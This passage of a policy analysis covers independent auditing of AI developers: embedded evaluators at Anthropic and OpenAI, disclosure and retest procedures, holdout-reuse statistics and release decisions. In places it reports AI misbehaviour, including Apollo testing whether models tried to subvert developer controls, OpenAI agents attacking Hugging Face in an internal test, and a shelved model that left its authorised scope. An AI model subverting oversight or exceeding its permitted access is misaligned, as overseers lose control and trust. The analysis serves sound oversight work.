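| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, model architecture | Only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
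| Who sets priorities | METR controls its methods and criteria | OpenAI and Apollo agree on the claims, and Apollo tests them independently |

Anthropic gave METR's team company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as telling employees they could treat the evaluators like colleagues who work on alignment risk. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the model's architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share details when the risk justifies it. This exception is sensible as long as someone other than the team being audited decides when it applies.

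METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio is at the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. The middle level offers more information, but not employee-level access. Reuters reported that Accenture's planned evaluations would include adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. In October, the partnerships other than METR's were still at an early stage. Anthropic's broad promises therefore describe METR's access, but not yet that of every evaluator the company names.

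OpenAI divided its programme by subject. Apollo has the task closest to an independent audit, as it will test these claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and records of changes made during training. Apollo can use these to examine how a model came to behave as it does, which a test before launch could not show. The claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them. If Apollo found one clear attempt at subversion during internal use, the third claim would be false. Finding no attempts would be weaker evidence that the claim is true, especially if the records were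 incomplete.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within that run. METR can sample checkpoints, examine training records and design its own experiments. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again. METR therefore has considerable freedom to choose its methods, but much less say in what it investigates.

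Transluce, an AI research organisation, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps and possible improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This methodology review is useful as feedback, and it could also help outsiders decide how much to trust OpenAI's test results if they can see which gaps OpenAI has left open.

Goodfire's work is even more clearly feedback because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. The work may well improve safety more than another audit would, but Goodfire shouldn't then certify the results.

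### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Some safety researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, thought OpenAI's terms fell short of the employee-like access it had promised. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

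The rules on staff contact are probably the most serious restriction. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager is ignoring a danger may decide not to speak. The approved experts can explain how a system is supposed to work, but other employees may be more willing to describe how it fails. METR proposed in October that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, which would largely solve this problem.

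OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees and request official statements about things they learned informally. These provisions ease the restrictions, but the company still finds out who wants to talk and about what. The lack of a common standard is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's pilot is so much more restrictive than Anthropic's.

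Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, said that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack and so knew what such work requires, though Korbak might have had reasons to be critical of a former employer.

The complaint about narrow scope is only partly persuasive. An audit needs specific claims, and six people could not examine everything OpenAI does in four months. But the agreed boundaries could stop Apollo from following evidence beyond them. If Apollo finds a suspicious pattern in one training run and wants to check an earlier run that isn't on the list, OpenAI could refuse on grounds of security or intellectual property, even though it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.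 A better agreement would keep the four claims and give Apollo a right to any record that could reasonably disprove them.

### Staying for a long time without becoming an adviser

The longer evaluators work alongside a developer, the more tempting it is for them to give advice. An engineer who has worked near an evaluator for months may casually ask whether a planned fix looks adequate. An answer could save weeks of work, but an evaluator who suggests a change will later be judging their own idea. Evaluators may also come to share the company's assumptions, or find it harder to criticise people they know personally.

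An auditor can quickly take on several roles with one developer, as METR has with Anthropic. According to METR's list of publications, between March and November 2026 it tested the company's monitoring, reviewed sections of several risk reports and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. In October it also placed its team inside the company. Anthropic could act on criticism from each project before METR's next verdict. This gives METR many opportunities to review improvements it has prompted, although it doesn't show that METR has become lenient.

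The GovAI proposal could create the same problem. Its continuous evaluators would publish recommendations that the developer hasn't yet addressed, then test whether its fixes work. This is good for safety because the developer can't just announce a fix and wait for the evaluators to leave. But if the recommendations are detailed designs, the evaluators will be testing fixes they designed themselves.

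An auditor becomes an adviser by helping to choose the repair, not by staying a long time. This can happen on the first day, or never. Short visits also have a serious weakness, because evaluators who don't know the systems depend on the developer to show them where to look. Long access is worth having, as long as rules separate finding faults from fixing them.

The agreement should let embedded auditors describe a fault, provide evidence and explain what a successful repair must achieve. They shouldn't choose the repair method, write the code or approve a design in advance. If they must advise on a repair in an emergency, someone else should judge that repair, and the audit report should list the advice. Listing it would discourage casual consulting and let readers see which parts of the verdict the advice might have affected.

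Auditors should also commit to their verdict in writing before the developer responds to it. METR (2026) did something similar in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, explained the differences, and used the original's summary on its website. Readers could see what METR thought of the report before its criticism led Anthropic to improve it.

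Rotation would help with the more gradual effects of familiarity. Replacing two members of a six-person team every four months would give each person a year inside the company and always leave four experienced members in place. Charnock and colleagues cite American banking as a precedent for cooling-off periods, since certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

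Even with these rules, the embedded team shouldn't be solely responsible for testing the final checkpoint. Its members know where the system is weak, so they should tell the final testers which risks to examine and which records to distrust. The testers should then choose new test cases themselves, without showing the cases to the embedded team or the developer.

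## Telling the developer about faults, fixing them and testing again

When an audit finds a fault before launch, the developer will usually want to fix it and have the model tested again. The auditor then has to judge a model that has changed because of the audit, using a test the developer now knows something about. The second result is much more useful if both sides follow a fixed order of steps.

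### The procedure

In the hypothetical audit of cyber safeguards, the protocol allows no failures in 299 malicious requests, but the model gives usable help with six of them.

1. The auditor records its verdict before telling the developer anything. It notes that the named checkpoint failed on six requests, saves the transcripts, and gives a dated copy to someone the developer doesn't control.
2. The auditor decides what to disclose, following rules in the protocol. It has to tell the developer that the model failed. It may also hand over some of the six conversations, and it marks each request it discloses as used.
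3. The developer responds by an agreed deadline. It can repair the safeguard, restrict who may use the model, accept the risk, or argue that the finding is wrong. If it argues that one of the requests was harmless, the protocol's panel decides, and the original count stays on record beside any corrected one.
4. The auditor tests the new version on fresh requests, keeping the same claim and scoring rule. The protocol has already set the pass mark for retests.
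5. The auditor reports both results. It states which version each belongs to, what it told the developer in between, and what the developer changed.

Recording the verdict first matters because discussion can change an auditor's mind for bad reasons as well as good ones. After an hour on the phone with the engineers who built the safeguard, an auditor may start to see two of the six failures as borderline. They may really be borderline, but readers can judge that only if they can see the count from before the call.

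Reporting the results of both the first test and the retest matters because a failure followed by a pass is still evidence that the developer's own testing missed something, and it may have missed other things too.

### Dangers that can't wait

An auditor would normally finish its planned tests before disclosing faults, so that the developer doesn't change the system halfway through. But suppose that on the second day of a three-week audit, a tester finds a short prompt that lets an outsider take over a coding agent the developer's customers already use. The auditor should send the developer the prompt and the transcript that day.

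Once a developer knows about a fault, the auditor can't reuse the test case that revealed it, and probably can't reuse similar ones. The auditor can write replacements in a few days, but nobody can undo an attack on a customer, and someone else may find the same prompt while the auditor keeps it secret. Auditors should write more cases than they plan to use, so that an urgent disclosure doesn't leave them without a test.

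The same rule should apply to models that only the developer's staff can use, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If nobody outside the audit can run the model, the auditor can usually wait until the current round of testing ends before telling the developer about the fault.

The protocol should define an urgent danger in advance, for example as a fault that someone could exploit now to cause serious harm. The lead auditor should decide within hours, and disclose if in doubt. Some precautions limit the damage to the audit:

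- The auditor saves its finding before contacting the developer, which takes minutes.
- It sends the details to the developer's security team, which can block the attack without passing the prompt to the people who train the model.
- It asks the developer to keep an isolated copy of the original system, so that the planned tests can continue. If that isn't possible, it treats all later results as belonging to a new version.

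### How much each kind of feedback reveals

When a fault isn't urgent, the auditor can choose how much to tell the developer. The table ranks four kinds of feedback from least to most revealing.

| Feedback | What the developer can do with it | What the auditor can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Decide whether to keep working | The same cases, a limited number of times |
| A score | See whether the last change helped, and choose between versions | The same cases, but fewer times |
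| A category of fault, such as malicious requests split across several messages | Aim the repair at that kind of request | New cases, including some of that kind |
| A full transcript | Reproduce the failure and block it | That case only as a check that the old attack no longer works |

It often works best to name the category and disclose only some of the transcripts. In the example, the auditor could disclose two of the six. If the repaired model refuses those two requests but still helps with the other four, the developer has probably blocked only what it saw. But engineers may need all six transcripts to diagnose a subtle fault, in which case the auditor should hand them over and write new test cases.

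The cost of pass-or-fail answers can be calculated. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 independent cases drawn at random from a larger pool. By luck, a model may fail fewer of these cases than its failure rate on the whole pool would suggest. For a model that the developer chose without any information about the cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how likely this is:

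chance that the test understates the failure rate by m or more ≤ exp(−2nm²)

Here n is the number of cases and m is the margin, written as a fraction. For 95% confidence, the auditor sets the right-hand side to 0.05:

m = √(ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.039

The margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the model fails 2% of the cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5.9% of the pool.

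Suppose the developer asks ten times whether its latest version passes, and uses each answer to decide what to change next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) deals with this problem by counting the possible sequences of answers. Ten pass-or-fail answers can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sequences. If the developer follows a fixed plan, each sequence leads to one final model, so there are at most 1,024 possible final models. Anyone who knew the plan could in principle list them all before the test began.

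The test might be too kind to any model on that list. The chance that it understates the failure rate of at least one by m or more is at most 1,024 times the limit for a single model:

1,024 × exp(−2nm²) = 0.05, so m = √(ln(1,024 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.070

The margin has grown to 7.0 points, so a model that fails 2% of the cases might fail almost 9% of the pool. The auditor would need about 3,300 cases to bring the margin back to 3.9 points.

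A developer that stops testing the first time it passes learns less, because every earlier answer must have been a fail. There are only 11 different models it could end up with, and the margin is 5.2 points.

An exact score on 1,000 cases has 1,001 possible values, so reporting one to the developer widens the margin about as much as giving ten pass-or-fail answers. Ten exact scores would widen it to 19 points. Rounding each score to the nearest five points leaves 21 possible values and reduces that margin to about 13 points. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have long rounded scores and limited resubmissions for this reason, although Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call these measures poorly understood and propose a leaderboard method with proven guarantees.

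All these margins are worst cases, and a developer that isn't trying to exploit the answers will usually gain less from them. Hoeffding's inequality also gives wider margins than necessary when failures are rare. If the rule allows no failures, the auditor can instead combine the same count of 1,024 models with the exact calculation behind the figure of 299. The auditor would then need 988 requests to support a limit of 1% after giving ten pass-or-fail answers on the same requests.

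The number of possible answers doesn't fully measure how much feedback gives away. If the auditor replies with "pass" or one of seven categories of fault, there are only eight possible answers, far fewer than for an exact score. But a category also tells the developer about the whole pool. If many of the pool's requests are split across several messages, the developer can fix that weakness and score well on any sample from the pool without relying on luck, while the model stays weak against attacks that the pool hardly covers. The category therefore ranks above the score in the table.

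### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method for answering many more questions with the same private cases, which they call the reusable holdout. In an audit, the developer would have an open set of cases and the auditor a private set, both drawn at random from the same pool. It would work as follows:

1. The developer chooses a version of the model and measures its failure rate on the open cases.
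2. The auditor's software runs that version on the private cases and compares the two rates.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, such as one percentage point with some random noise added, the software returns the open-set rate. The developer learns only that the two rates roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, the software returns the private-set rate with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget set at the start.
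5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

Suppose a version fails 2% of the open cases and 2.4% of the private ones. The software returns 2%, which the developer already knew. After more tuning, a new version fails 1% of the open cases but 6% of the private ones. The software might return 5.7%, from which the developer can tell that the improvement was mostly limited to the open cases.

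The method works because most answers reveal very little, and the noise hides the effect of any single private case. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the number of answers that can use up some of the budget grows roughly as the square of the private set's size, so doubling the cases allows about four times as many. The number of questions whose answers don't use any of the budget can be far larger.

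Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 data points with random labels and 10,000 random attributes each, split equally between a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst used both sets to pick 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label, and built a classifier from them. No classifier could do better than 50% on such data, but this one appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. When the analyst used the reusable holdout instead, the false improvement disappeared. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the method still let the analyst find a good classifier.

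However, the experiment used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires. Under the proof's conditions, keeping ten answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence would take about 4.1 million private cases, even with a budget of one. Few auditors could obtain that many. An auditor with 1,000 cases might still find the method a sensible precaution, but shouldn't claim the proven guarantee.

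The method also fails if the developer sees the private prompts by another route, such as a server log.

Hardt argues that attempts to restrict how people analyse data are bound to fail, and that it is better to give them tools that make it safe to reuse data. This is persuasive for everyday development, where engineers may compare hundreds of versions. A final audit covers few versions and the auditor controls the cases, so it is simpler to give the developer few answers and use fresh cases. The reusable holdout seems better suited to a long embedded assessment in which the developer wants frequent feedback.

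### Choosing cases for the retest

If the audit found that the model helped when an attacker split a malicious request across several messages, the auditor should test the fix with both the disclosed attacks and new split requests that use different wording and targets. The developer may have blocked only the attacks it was shown.

The auditor should use a fresh random sample from the whole pool to decide whether the model meets the pass mark, because a repair can create a weakness elsewhere. The auditor should also try some harmless requests, because a safeguard that now refuses every long conversation about computer security would do well on the malicious requests but be useless to people who defend networks.

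New test cases may be easier than the old ones. Suppose the original model failed 10% of the old cases and the repaired model fails 3% of the new ones. The auditor can check how much of that improvement came from the repair by running the original model on the new cases too. If the original model fails only 4% of them, most of the apparent improvement came from the change of cases.

### Limiting repeated attempts

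Testing on fresh cases keeps a developer from passing by tuning its model to the old ones, but the model can still pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark is at most 3 failures in 100 cases. A model that really fails 5% of the time has about a 26% chance of passing.

If the model fails, the developer may make a change that has no effect and ask for another test. The chance of failing five independent tests in a row is 0.742⁵, or about 23%, so a model that hasn't improved has about a 77% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

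An auditor can cap the number of attempts, make each retest larger, or pool the results. The table compares these remedies for that model and for a better one that fails 2% of the time, assuming neither model changes between attempts.

| Rule | Chance that the 5% model passes | Chance that the 2% model passes | Most cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, at most 3 failures in 100 | 26% | 86% | 100 |
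| Up to two such attempts | 45% | 98% | 200 |
| Up to five such attempts | 77% | Over 99% | 500 |
| Up to five attempts, each allowing at most 15 failures in 500 | 9.5% | Over 99% | 2,500 |
| Five batches of 100 pooled into one verdict, at most 15 failures in total | 2% | 95% | 500 |

A cap on attempts is cheap and easy to enforce, but it doesn't improve a weak test. Even with a single attempt, the worse model passes about a quarter of the time. A strict cap may also be unfair to a developer that needs three good-faith attempts to fix a difficult fault.

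Larger retests distinguish good models from bad ones much better, but they need many more cases. If the tests are automated, the extra cases may add little expense. If experts have to write each case and grade each answer, 2,500 cases may be impractical, and the auditor will have to allow fewer attempts.

Pooling gives the best result for the money, but only if the model stays the same. Suppose a developer repairs a model that failed 12 cases in 100, and the new version fails 1 in 100. Pooling the two tests gives a failure rate of 6.5%, which describes neither version. The auditor must also wait for all five batches before giving its verdict. If the auditor stops as soon as the running total is good enough, the worse model again has at least a 26% chance of passing, because it can pass on the first batch.

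The best remedy therefore depends on whether the developer has changed the model. If it hasn't, and disputes a result as bad luck, the auditor can agree on a total number of cases, then run the extra ones and pool all the results. If it has, the auditor should run a larger test on the new version alone. Two repairs seem a reasonable limit before a launch. The report should list every attempt, because a reader who sees only the last one can't judge how much luck contributed to the result.

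### Two reviews by METR

METR has twice had to decide how to report a developer's response to criticism, both times while reviewing the developer's evidence rather than running its own tests on a model.

In its 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss retraining experiment, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

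Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A high score by gpt-oss could therefore have affected whether OpenAI classified the model's biological capability as High under the Preparedness Framework.

On METR's advice, OpenAI trained the model on laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. This made sense because the claim was that even an attacker who retrained the model couldn't make it reach the High level. If the model falls short of that level despite the training, the evidence for the claim is stronger. In most audits, though, training on material that resembles a test would spoil the results.

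In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company reported that all the outside reviewers together had made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. The changes included a new troubleshooting test whose questions the model had not seen, and separate reporting of failures caused by refusals. The company also explained why it declined the other three urgent recommendations:

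- It didn't give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, because it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- It kept ProtocolQA in its assessment, although a reviewer wanted to drop the test as an imperfect measure of real laboratory work. OpenAI thought that removing it would leave a major gap.
- It didn't compare open and closed models by counting refusals as zero, because its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless tasks that stood in for dangerous ones.

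Keeping ProtocolQA was reasonable, since an imperfect warning is usually better than none. The reason for not making more attempts is weaker, because it rests partly on what OpenAI expected to find. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations, so these three probably came from other reviewers.

METR wrote that OpenAI had reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for the High classification, which METR counted as only partly addressed. OpenAI first described its classification as a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but didn't share them. An auditor should make its own count of the recommendations a developer has carried out, as METR did.

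In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between an early draft and the published version of OpenAI's research paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), because it considered drafts confidential. METR said the edit didn't alter its conclusions, but readers lost a way to compare the experiment before and after the criticism. METR checked OpenAI's response by reading the published paper and ran no new tests. According to the paper, OpenAI had experimented on a near-final checkpoint with capabilities similar to the final model's.

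METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have become easier to follow. When METR (2025) reviewed a report on sabotage risk, METR and Anthropic both revised their documents several times before publication, and METR described the process in an appendix. In March 2026, METR (2026) instead published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It did the same for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research.

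Anthropic based this argument mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR called the summary inaccurate and recorded a significant issue.

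METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* removed two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. One was about the missing answer, and the other was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements. METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence.

METR's criticisms of the survey itself remained. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Readers who compare the two reviews can see that Anthropic's corrections would make the report more accurate but wouldn't strengthen the survey.

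METR wrote the updated review before Anthropic had published the changes, so it was assessing promised corrections. METR said it would publish another update if the public version differed in ways that materially affected its opinions, and it recommended that readers use the original review. That is the right default, because a developer may not fix a fault as promised.

Anthropic had chances to respond before METR finished even the original review. METR sent the company a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then shared both finished versions on 27 April. Those exchanges may have corrected honest mistakes, and METR reported no pressure to soften its conclusions. But to show what it thought before hearing Anthropic's reply, METR would have had to record its verdict before sending the list in March.

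## Using audit findings to decide whether to release a model

An audit result doesn't settle whether to release a model, even if a retest confirms it. A model that passes may have a fault the auditor missed, and one that fails may be sound. Somebody has to weigh the harm a hidden fault could do against the drawbacks of delaying release, and take responsibility for the decision.

### A worked decision

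All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 6% of models like the one under audit have a serious hidden fault. The audit catches 70% of these faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Of every 1,000 such models, 60 are faulty, and the audit misses 18 of them. The other 940 are sound, and the audit clears 846. A clean result therefore leaves this chance of a fault:

18 ÷ (18 + 846) ≈ 2.1%

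Suppose also that releasing a faulty model would do 50 times as much harm as a delay, and that the delay would give the developer time to find and remove the fault. On average, releasing then costs less than waiting only if

chance of a fault × 50 < 1

which means a chance below 2%. The clean result just misses this limit, so the developer should wait.

A flagged model has a 31% chance of being faulty (42 out of 136). Most flagged models are sound, but the expected harm from releasing one is still about 15 times the cost of a delay. The developer should therefore wait whatever the auditor reports. This audit might help engineers find faults, but it can't affect the decision to launch now. A better audit could:

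| Share of faults the audit catches | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Expected harm of release (delay = 1) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.71 | Wait |
| 60% | 2.8% | 1.38 | Wait |
| 70% | 2.1% | 1.04 | Wait |
| 80% | 1.4% | 0.70 | Release |
| 90% | 0.7% | 0.35 | Release |

Release becomes justified at a catch rate of about 71%. Auditors are unlikely to know the rate that precisely, because they can only estimate it by testing the audit itself. The starting figure of 6% is just as uncertain. If it were 5%, the chance of a fault after the original audit would be 1.7%, low enough to justify release. When a decision is this close, gathering more evidence is more useful than debating the numbers. If a second audit with the same error rates and independent mistakes also found no fault, the chance of a fault would fall from 2.1% to 0.7%.

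The limit of 2% also depends on what the developer would do with the extra time. If a delay would remove only half of the hidden faults, releasing becomes the better choice at any chance below 4%. A developer that wants to launch can therefore argue that waiting wouldn't help, so whoever decides should ask how it would use the delay before accepting that argument.

The ratio of 50 is even easier to manipulate. The developer pays for most of a delay, while a fault may mainly harm other people, so the developer has a reason to choose a low ratio. Lowering the ratio to 40 raises the limit to 2.5%, which allows the model from the first calculation to go on sale. The board should fix the ratio before the audit begins, for the same reason that the auditor fixes the pass mark beforehand.

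### Four rules for acting on a verdict

A developer can agree in advance how much force the auditor's verdict will have.

| Rule | Who is accountable | How the developer can evade it | How someone can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The executive who approves the launch | Ignore the finding | The executive cites the audit as support for a decision already made |
| Duty to answer in writing | The executive who signs the answer | Reply vaguely, or promise a repair without a date | The auditor demands answers to dozens of trivial points |
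| Presumption against release | The senior body that overrules the verdict | Appoint people who always overrule, or narrow the audit until it finds nothing | The body approves a risky launch and shares the blame so widely that nobody bears it |
| Veto | The auditor | Hire a lenient auditor, or call the launch a preview | The auditor blocks sound models to protect its reputation, or trades approval for favours |

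The release of GPT-5.5 shows how much the choice of rule matters. AISI had broken the safeguards and couldn't confirm that OpenAI's later updates worked. Because AISI's findings were only advice, OpenAI could launch on its own judgment. Under a duty to answer, an executive would have had to explain in writing why the launch couldn't wait for another retest. Under a presumption, the safeguards would have counted as unproven until AISI confirmed the repair, and a senior body would have had to sign off on any launch before then. With a veto, AISI could have held up the launch even if OpenAI was right that the safeguards were sound.

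For serious findings in a private audit, the best rule seems to be a presumption against release, which makes waiting the default but leaves responsibility with the company that built the model and profits from it. An auditor with a veto would be blamed for an accident but lose nothing from a delay, so it would probably block too many releases. In the worked example, an audit with a veto would stop 94 sound models for every 42 faulty ones. That may be justified when the possible harm is very large, but a private firm chosen by the developer is poorly placed to make that decision. The argument for a veto is stronger when the auditor is a public body that answers to the law and whose decisions can be appealed.

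For less serious findings, requiring the developer to respond is enough. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt, when they will do so, and why they are declining the rest. OpenAI did part of this voluntarily after the gpt-oss review. Its reasons varied in quality, but outsiders could at least see which ones were weak.

### Outside findings in the safety frameworks

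Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the company's risk report with staff comments and any outside feedback available by then. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. Afterwards they share the report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

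The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

Outside review can easily come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends its risk report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so a launch may fall between two reviews.

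A full outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. According to Anthropic's published change log, since April 2026 the trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. This is a useful safeguard because the trust can act without waiting for the executives.

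No outside finding binds Anthropic under the policy. The closest thing to a binding rule is a promise that applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic judges both the argument and the size of its lead, and the promise lapses if it no longer believes the lead is significant. The board can also change the policy, and an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out in the forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* that the company has always been able to revise it.

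Anthropic defends not making firmer commitments by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace of development. That is a serious argument against promising to stop regardless of what competitors do, but it doesn't explain why executives can decide before the outside reviewers have finished. Waiting 30 days for comments is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause.

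OpenAI and Google DeepMind make weaker promises about outside evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for independent evaluations "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses external evaluations "as appropriate". Under this wording, neither company has to wait for an outside result or act on it. OpenAI says outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions, so they are advisory. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments likewise describes them as complementing a company's own governance without replacing it.

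### What moved actual decisions

OpenAI published its account of external testing partly to show how such tests had affected deployment. Its clearest example is the review of gpt-oss, and METR confirmed that this review led OpenAI to change its experiment. OpenAI also cites the biology experts' scores for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, but outsiders can't tell whether different scores would have changed the decision. OpenAI gives no example of an outside finding that delayed or stopped a launch.

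In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because of its own test results. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent with this fault might change files or contact systems that nobody had asked it to touch. A company's account of its own tests is more believable when it leads to a costly decision than when it supports a launch. But outsiders can't judge from the press report how often the model failed, or whether an independent auditor would have caught the same fault.

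Anthropic made a similar decision without citing a specific fault. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the postponement a precaution rather than a response to a safety problem. The company said it would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. Outsiders could in principle check whether it did both, but neither step was an audit finding.

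Outside findings have influenced smaller decisions. During METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, the evaluator discovered that the company wasn't monitoring calls made by subagents, which are AI agents working for other agents. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. But such a quick fix takes little effort, and a company willing to make it might still resist an auditor who recommends delaying a launch.

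### How release pressure changes the audit

Developers have more reason to influence an audit when its verdict has more power over release. They can easily ignore advice, so they have little reason to interfere with it. But when a bad verdict can cost months of sales, a developer gains a lot from giving the auditor less time, a narrower scope or a reason to soften the findings.

Late access is harmful because it lowers the catch rate. Suppose the auditor in the worked example would catch 80% of serious faults in three weeks, but a late checkpoint leaves it one week and it catches 60%. The chance of a serious fault after a clean result is then 2.8% instead of 1.4%, which changes the right decision from release to waiting. In both cases, the auditor can truthfully report that it found no serious fault.

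The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. This makes technical sense, but it lets developers choose how thorough their own audits will be. It would be better for the protocol to set a minimum testing period. If the auditor gets less time, it should report that it has no verdict, and the presumption against release should apply as it would if the model had failed the audit.

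A developer can narrow the audit's scope openly, by refusing to include a risky feature, or indirectly. Charnock and colleagues warn that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding, because doing so would delay the planned work. They also warn that developers who can choose when to commission an assessment may do so when they expect a good result. The protocol can deal with the first problem by setting aside time for unplanned work, and regular assessments deal with the second.

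Softened wording is harder to detect. An auditor who found that a model helped with 6 of 299 malicious requests could write that the safeguards failed the agreed test, or that they "performed well, with limited exceptions". Both descriptions fit the data, but a busy director might approve a launch after reading the second. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators might choose the softer wording because they hope for future work or fear legal action. A contractual promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope would reduce that fear. The protocol can also limit the auditor's choice of words by allowing only three verdicts on each claim: supported, not supported, and not enough evidence.

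Investors add to the pressure on release decisions, but they don't always react badly to a delay. Anthropic announced its pause just eleven days after becoming a listed company, and Amodei called such delays costly. Yet Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the news. This was one company on one day, and investors might react very differently if an auditor had forced the delay by finding a dangerous fault.

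### Releasing with conditions

Release and delay aren't the only options. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer could offer the model only to vetted customers. This would reduce the harm from a hidden fault from 50 times the cost of a delay to 10 times, and the lost sales would cost 0.3 of a delay. After a clean result from the audit with a 70% catch rate, the expected cost would be:

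- 1.04 for a full release
- 1.00 for waiting
- 0.51 for the limited release (0.021 × 10 + 0.3)

The limited release is the best choice here. With a 90% catch rate, however, a full release would have a loss of 0.35 and a limited one 0.37, so the restriction would no longer be worthwhile. Limited release is therefore most useful when the evidence is fairly good but not good enough to justify a full release.

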